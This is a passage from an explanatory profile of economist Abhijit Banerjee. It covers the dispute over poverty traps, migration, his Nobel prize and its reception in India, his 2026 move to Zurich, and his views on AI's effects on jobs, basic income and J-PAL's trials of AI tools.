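Ethiopia had shown some of the best early results, but the gains there faded. *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia* (Barker, Karlan and colleagues, 2023) found that consumption was 18 percent higher among programme families after three years and 9 percent higher after seven. The comparison families were catching up, much as they do in the invented village without a trap. The share of comparison families in which everyone got enough food every day rose from 34 percent at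 the start to 83 percent. The programme families had not slid back, and their livestock was worth about $2,450 in the seventh year, almost exactly the same as in the third. The programme seems to have brought forward progress that many of these families would have made anyway.

The best evidence for a poverty trap was the wealth threshold in data from Bangladesh, where BRAC gave most of the women in its programme a cow. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) puts the threshold at 9,309 taka ($504), slightly more than the price of a typical cow. A family with a cow and a cart to take milk to market might get ahead, while a family with only the cow might lose it.

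Dean Karlan, Amol Singh Raswan and Christopher Udry challenged this finding in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps* (2026). Karlan and Udry had worked on the six-country trial with Banerjee. The three found no such threshold in the six countries or in another BRAC programme in Bangladesh. They also re-examined the original Bangladesh data and raised two problems.

The first concerns families who reported owning nothing four years later. Balboni and colleagues used logarithms, which measure proportional changes. Zero has no logarithm, so they in effect added 1,000 taka to everyone's assets. Adding 100 or 10,000 taka instead changes how much a family that lost everything affects the average, and the threshold disappears with either figure. When assets are measured in taka rather than logarithms, they grew on average at every starting level.

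The second problem is that Balboni and colleagues counted the cow as part of each family's starting wealth, at the typical local price. Nearly half the households lived in areas where that price alone exceeded the threshold, so even a family that owned nothing else counted as above it. Of the 1,549 families who had reported no assets before the programme, 769 fell above the threshold and 780 below it, purely because of where they lived. When Karlan and colleagues looked separately at areas where cows were expensive and areas where they were cheap, the S-shape disappeared. The families above the threshold may have done better because they lived in places where livestock paid better.

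The second objection seems to me harder to answer, because it offers another explanation for the same pattern. Karlan and colleagues themselves say it does not show that there are no traps. The data are noisy, and the gifts may have been too small to bring families near a threshold. In their reply, *Why do people stay poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) stress that households differ. If a skilled farmer needs one cow to get ahead and her neighbour needs three, averaging over both households could hide both traps.

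For a government choosing a programme, the dispute matters mainly because it affects how much to give each family. If there is a poverty trap, small gifts are wasted, so it makes sense to give a lot to fewer families. Otherwise, giving less to more families could do as much good. The programme can be worth running either way, since its benefits in West Bengal over ten years were almost four times its cost.

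### Why people stay where they are

*Good Economics for Hard Times* (2019), Banerjee and Duflo's second popular book, applies economics to political disputes in both rich and poor countries. One of its central questions is why more people don't move to distant cities, even though the families in West Bengal gained a good deal from relatives who did.

Banerjee and Duflo dispute two things many voters believe, that poor people will pour into rich countries if allowed to and that they will push down wages there. International migrants make up about 3 percent of the world's population, roughly the same share as in 1960. Their best-known evidence on wages comes from 1980, when Cuba let people leave from the port of Mariel and about 125,000 of them went to the United States, many to Miami. The city's workforce grew by about 7 percent in a few months, yet the economist David Card found no fall in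 local wages compared with similar cities. One reason may be that migrants also spend money, which creates work for others.

George Borjas, a Harvard economist, rejects that reading of Miami. He looked only at non-Hispanic men who had not finished high school, the workers most likely to compete with the Cubans, and found that their wages fell by 10 to 30 percent. Other economists answered that his sample was tiny and that its racial make-up had changed at about the same time, which alone could have caused the fall. This dispute weakens Miami as evidence for either side, although Banerjee and Duflo also rely on studies from other places.

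Contrary to simple theory, many people stay where they are even when they could earn much more elsewhere. In northern Bangladesh, where work runs short before the harvest, researchers offered families about the price of a bus ticket if someone would go to a city to look for work. The offer led 22 percent of households to send somebody, and those families ate better. Many sent someone again the next year without being paid. Most families could have found the money for the bus fare themselves, so it was evidently not the only obstacle. Banerjee and Duflo suggest that people fear failing far from home, where they know nobody who could help, and that many overestimate the dangers.

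The charity Evidence Action offered the Bangladeshi scheme to many more families in 2017, found no effect on migration, and closed it in 2019. The early result still shows that some people were missing a good opportunity, but it does not reliably predict how many would move if a government tried to help.

Banerjee and Duflo use the same reluctance to explain why trade hurts some places for so long. In textbook models, workers who lose their jobs to imports move to industries or towns that are growing. India cut its tariffs sharply from 1991, and poverty fell nationally. But Petia Topalova, a former student of theirs, found that it fell more slowly in the districts most exposed to foreign competition, and few people left them. American towns that competed with Chinese factories had similar trouble. Banerjee and Duflo want governments to spend much more on helping people retrain and move, and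 to subsidise firms in hard-hit places that keep older workers who are unlikely to do either. They don't recommend a return to high tariffs, which would hurt other workers.

### The prize

In October 2019, a month before *Good Economics for Hard Times* came out, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2019) awarded the economics prize to Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer "for their experimental approach to alleviating global poverty". They shared the 9 million Swedish kronor equally.

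The academy credited Kremer and his colleagues with showing how powerful the approach could be, through field experiments on schooling in western Kenya in the mid-1990s. It credited Banerjee and Duflo, who often worked with Kremer, with soon applying the method to other questions and countries. The prize mainly recognised their practice of dividing the problem of poverty into smaller questions and answering them with careful experiments. Banerjee's early theory did not feature in the announcement.

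As evidence of practical impact, the academy said that more than five million Indian children had benefited from remedial tutoring as a direct result of one of the laureates' studies, and it pointed to heavy subsidies for preventive health care in many countries. The number of children reached is little guide to how much each learned, which depended on how schools ran the programme, as the failures in Bihar and Uttarakhand had shown. The subsidies are even less clear as evidence of the laureates' impact, because governments had other reasons to make vaccines and mosquito nets cheap.

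### The reception in India

Many Indians celebrated the prize, but it also drew Banerjee into party politics. Before the general election earlier that year, the opposition Congress party had consulted him on its minimum income plan, known as NYAY. Congress promised 72,000 rupees a year to each of the poorest 50 million families, which would have cost about 3.6 trillion rupees a year. It lost the election heavily to the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP).

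In the week of the prize, Banerjee said the Indian economy was doing badly. Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, congratulated him but called his thinking left-wing and said Indian voters had rejected it along with NYAY. The election was fought over many issues, so its result is poor evidence of what voters thought of NYAY, and even weaker evidence of what they thought of Banerjee, who was one of the advisers on it.

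Banerjee replied that the minister was questioning his professionalism. Congress had asked him for facts, such as how many people lived below a certain income, and he said he would have given the BJP the same answers. He added that he and his colleagues had worked with several BJP state governments, including Gujarat's under Narendra Modi. Modi, by then prime minister, met him in Delhi a few days later and publicly praised his work.

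## Where does he work now, and what has he said about AI and jobs?

Banerjee stayed at MIT full-time for almost seven years after the prize. Since July 2026 his main post has been at the University of Zurich, where he is Lemann Foundation Professor in Economics. Duflo moved with him, and her August CV lists a chair of the same name as her current post (Duflo, 2026). Banerjee also has a part-time post at MIT, and a spokesperson said he would spend part of each academic year there, teaching and advising graduate students (The Tech, *Nobel-winning economics professors Banerjee and Duflo to join the University of Zurich*, 2025). He is still one of J-PAL's directors. Many profiles give only his old title, Ford Foundation International Professor of Economics at MIT.

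### Why Zurich?

Many reports connected the move with American cuts to research and foreign aid. The Tech noted that the US government had closed its aid agency, USAID, that year, and that Duflo had signed an article in Le Monde criticising the Trump administration's attacks on science. It also listed professors who had left Yale and Northwestern over similar worries. But it did not quote Banerjee on why he moved, and Duflo's article is weak evidence of his reasons.

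Banerjee's published explanation for the move is bland. In the University of Zurich's October 2025 announcement, *Nobel Laureates Duflo and Banerjee to Join UZH*, he says Zurich will be "an excellent environment" for his and Duflo's research and policy work. The couple had worked closely with Zurich's economists for years. He would be unlikely to criticize the US in a new employer's press release, so American politics may still have mattered to him.

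Zurich could also offer 26 million Swiss francs (about $33 million) given by the Lemann Foundation, a Brazilian non-profit set up by the billionaire Jorge Paulo Lemann, for the two chairs and a new research centre. According to the foundation's *Under the leadership of Nobel Prize–winning economists Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee*, this initial sum also covers running costs, scholarships for Brazilians and small trials of new policies.

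### A Swiss centre for Brazil

The university announced the centre as the Lemann Center for Development, Education and Public Policy, with Duflo and Banerjee in charge. It is meant to do research that governments can use, train people to evaluate policies, and bring researchers together with education officials, above all in Brazil. The founders also plan to extend ADEPT, a programme started by J-PAL, to Zurich. It lets students qualify for residential courses by doing well in online ones.

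The foundation has already paid for similar partnerships at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia, Illinois and Oxford. It promises that research in Zurich will be independent. That promise would matter most if a trial found that a school programme the foundation favoured did not work.

J-PAL, the university and the foundation launched their wider partnership, the Lemann Collaborative, in Brazil in March 2026, before the two economists started in Zurich. J-PAL's *April 2026 LAC Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), from its Latin America and Caribbean office, describes three events. Duflo taught civil servants in Brasília about randomized trials. Banerjee gave the opening lecture of the year to economics graduate students at the Federal University of Pará, in the Amazonian city of Belém. Both then joined a panel in São Paulo for the official launch.

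At the Belém lecture, J-PAL also opened a one-year training programme for young researchers from Brazil's North and Northeast, with priority for Black and Indigenous applicants. The mining company Vale is helping to pay for it.

### Should governments tax robots?

Banerjee wrote about automation well before the current AI systems existed. In *Good Economics for Hard Times* (2019), he and Duflo declined to predict how many jobs machines would take, because economists disagreed too much. But they took little comfort from the long run. British workers' wages fell during the early Industrial Revolution and, by their account, did not regain their 1755 level until 1820.

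They also drew on work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared American areas that adopted industrial robots at different rates. Each additional robot reduced an area's employment by about six jobs. This estimate covers factory robots, so it is a poor guide to how software will affect office work.

Banerjee and Duflo worried that taxes encourage firms to automate even when the machine is no better than the worker. For example, suppose a worker does a job for $90 and a machine can do it for $95, so the firm keeps the worker. If the government then adds a 10 percent payroll tax, the worker costs $99 and the firm buys the machine, although it uses up more resources than the labour it replaces. A 10 percent tax on the machine would raise its cost to $104.50 and save the job, but the same tax would not save the job if the machine could do it for $60.

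So there is a reasonable case for taxing robots, or for taxing labour less. But they thought officials would struggle to decide what counts as a robot, because much automation is built into machines that people still operate. The problem is even harder with AI. A hospital may buy one program that drafts letters, checks bills and transcribes dictation, and an inspector could not easily tell how many clerks it replaces.

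### The outsourcing forecast

In *AI 'work-free society' may not be happier, says Banerjee of MIT*, an interview for the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, Takami (2024) asked Banerjee how serious a threat AI was to employment. Banerjee pointed to business process outsourcing, in which Indian firms do office work for companies abroad. He said AI could increasingly do much of this work, such as medical transcription, and added, "I think a lot of those jobs will be lost."

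He added that the outcome would depend partly on how far wages could fall. Suppose an Indian firm charges $5 to transcribe an hour of dictation and pays the typist $4 of that, and AI then lowers the going price to $3. If the typist accepts $2, the firm can keep the contract and the job survives at half the pay, a loss that would not show up in a count of jobs. If she can earn $2.50 for the same time in a shop, she leaves and the job disappears.

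Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, estimated that the sector employed 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025, a net increase of 126,000, so the totals showed no collapse in the first year. But they include software engineers and many other workers as well as outsourced office staff, so transcription could have shrunk while the sector grew. The estimate also predates the much stronger AI systems of 2026, and Banerjee gave no date for his forecast.

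Even a layoff can be hard to interpret, because companies can have motives for blaming AI or for playing it down. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that AI was the reason. Tracking pay and employment in the particular tasks Banerjee had in mind would be a better test.

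### Better teachers and better prescriptions

Banerjee told Nikkei that the harder question in the short term was how many of these workers could learn to use AI in new jobs. He hoped AI could help with that by giving pupils material from the world's best teachers and adjusting it to what each pupil already knew.

Good evidence for the second half of this idea predates the current AI systems. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian used a lottery to give pupils in Delhi free places at after-school centres, where software matched exercises to each child's level. After four and a half months, the winners were ahead by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. The pupils also got extra teaching time and help from staff, so a school that only bought the software might see less benefit.

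For health care, Banerjee imagined a prescriber entering a patient's symptoms and learning what to give, or when to send the patient to hospital, "instead of prescribing something random". His research suggests that such advice would solve part of the problem. With Jishnu Das, Abhijit Chowdhury and Reshmaan Hussam, he tested a nine-month training course for people who practise medicine in rural West Bengal without a medical degree. The researchers sent actors with rehearsed symptoms to these practitioners. Training raised the share of cases they handled correctly by 7.9 percentage points, but they gave out just as many unnecessary medicines.

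Ignorance was evidently not the only reason for the bad prescriptions. Someone who earns money from selling pills may keep selling them whatever the software recommends, and patients may expect to be given some. An AI tool might still catch more of the cases that need a hospital, and that alone could make it worth having.

Banerjee thinks governments should pay for such uses because they are "not big money makers". That seems right for tools for villagers who can't pay much. The argument is weaker for tools that rich hospitals and schools also want, since companies will build those anyway and a government may only need to adapt them.

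### Would people rather work?

Some people who expect AI to take most jobs propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Banerjee told Nikkei that money would not be enough, because people find it very hard to fill their own time. He pointed to parts of America where jobs had disappeared and opioid deaths had risen sharply. But those places lost wages as well as work, and opioids were unusually easy to get, so their experience cannot show how people would fare if they lost their work but still had an income.

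An experiment can separate the value of work from the value of the income it brings. Banerjee cited one by his former student Reshmaan Hussam, who was also his co-author on the medical training trial. It took place in the Bangladeshi camps that house Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, and he said people there preferred less money with work to more money without it. Hussam published *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* in 2022 with Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra.

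Hussam and colleagues randomly divided 745 refugees into three groups. One got paid work, another got weekly cash of about the same value without having to work, and the third got neither. Comparing the workers with the cash group shows what the job added beyond its pay.

The workers' psychological well-being improved substantially more than that of people who got cash. In a 2021 version of the paper, the researchers reported that cash alone brought no improvement, although each weekly payment was more than ten times the recipients' initial savings. The benefits of work were concentrated among men.

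This comparison held pay roughly equal, so it does not test what Banerjee said about less money. Another part of the study does, and it found that 66 percent of those employed were willing to give up a cash payment and keep working without pay for a while. So he described the choice fairly, though about a third of the workers would not make it.

The figure comes from people who already had the job, and it applies to a short extension. They were also refugees who lived on food aid and had hardly any legal chance to work, and almost any occupation might be welcome in a camp like that. A retired teacher with a decent pension, a garden and a choir has much less need of a job to fill the week. But the refugees were very poor and still turned down money, so they must have valued the work a good deal.

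Banerjee and several colleagues are also testing a basic income in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gives adults in some villages about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. After the first two years, they found that people worked no less overall, though some had moved from wage jobs to their own businesses. This is good evidence that a small guaranteed income doesn't make poor people idle. It can't show how people would live without work, because hardly anyone could stop working on 75 cents a day.

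His doubts also depend on the country. In the 2019 book, he and Duflo supported a very small basic income in poor countries, where governments struggle to identify who is poor. They were more sceptical about rich countries because they thought people there who lost their jobs also lost much of their sense of who they were. If AI does replace most work, the refugee study suggests that governments should think about what people will do all day as well as what they will live on, but it does not show that people need paid jobs.

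### The middle class in 2026

In his 2026 interviews, Banerjee described a threat to the middle class, where earlier he had described a threat to one industry. During the March visit to Brazil, the newspaper O Globo headlined its interview with a quote from the laureates that technology threatens middle-class employment and "will be a great crisis". Folha de S.Paulo's headline gave their view more mildly, as a warning that AI could increase inequality and harm employment in Brazil. Both headlines attribute the views to the laureates together, so it is unclear from them which of the two put it so strongly.

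In June, Banerjee made the point more cautiously on his own. He told the news agency Lusa that AI may affect the middle class most because its jobs are at greater risk of replacement, according to Executive Digest's Portuguese report of the interview, *ENTREVISTA* (2026).

Research on which tasks AI can do gives this some support. In 2023 Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond of the International Labour Organization estimated that clerical work was by far the most exposed to the AI systems of the time. They thought AI could automate 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries but only 0.4 percent in low-income ones, where far fewer people work in offices. AI has improved a lot since then, so both figures are probably too low. The difference between them is still a reason to expect the poorest farmers and labourers won't be the first to lose their jobs.

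They could still suffer indirectly. A call-centre worker in an Indian city may employ a cleaner, eat at a street stall and send money to parents in a village. If she loses her job, all of them lose income. Programmes for the very poor, such as the livestock scheme Banerjee tested in West Bengal, would not reach her and were not designed to replace the money she sent her parents.

In a companion article from the same interview, Executive Digest reports that Banerjee wants governments to tax the richest people, both to reduce inequality and to make room in the budget for fighting poverty. If AI moves income from office workers to the owners of successful companies, such a tax could recover some of it without anyone having to define a robot or work out which workers were replaced by machines. But a country could lose its outsourcing jobs to AI while most of the new wealth went to people abroad,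 and a tax in Brazil or India would not easily reach owners who live in California.

### J-PAL's trials of AI

J-PAL now tests AI tools much as it tested tutors and lentils. In February 2026 it announced funding for eight studies through a programme called Project AI Evidence, according to MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations*. One study in Kenya tests whether AI can help career counsellors spot skills that job seekers have overlooked. Another, in Italy, tests tools meant to reduce teachers' gender bias. The programme's backers include Google's charitable arm and Amazon's cloud business, which have an obvious interest in the spread of AI.

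Banerjee's part in this seems to be small. He is a director of J-PAL, the organisation behind the programme, but not one of the programme's three chairs. J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence (PAIE)* names his fellow founder Sendhil Mullainathan as scientific adviser. Duflo is more directly involved in one of the AI projects listed there, working with the government of Tamil Nadu on a tool that uses data from 30,000 diagnostic tests to make health screening for old people cheaper.

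At a J-PAL seminar during India's AI summit in February 2026, researchers urged governments to be careful about what they buy. The economist Dean Karlan, who had worked with Banerjee on the livestock trials, said in Devex's *AI tools that actually do something* that there was more hype and excitement "than actual evidence" that the tools had an impact. Lorvo (2026), who works on AI policy at J-PAL, writes in *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* that an accurate flood forecast is of little use if it reaches families too late for them to act. Lorvo suggests that the biggest opportunity may be to help overworked nurses and teachers rather than replace them.

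That is a more hopeful picture than Banerjee's, but the two are compatible. A clinic with too few nurses can use AI to treat more patients, while a foreign hospital that uses AI for transcription may stop paying an Indian firm. The AI programme will also study generative AI in workplaces, particularly in poorer countries. A trial inside an outsourcing firm could show whether AI makes its staff faster, but not whether customers will still need the firm in five years, which is what Banerjee's forecast is about.

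One of the eight grants builds directly on his earlier work. Pratham, the charity behind the tutors in Vadodara, is developing an AI tool for Teaching at the Right Level, and Daron Acemoglu, Iqbal Dhaliwal and Francisco Gallego will study its effects on teachers and pupils. The tool could help a teacher plan lessons for children at very different levels. But unless schools also set aside time for the method, the tool may face the same obstacle as the teacher training did in Bihar.
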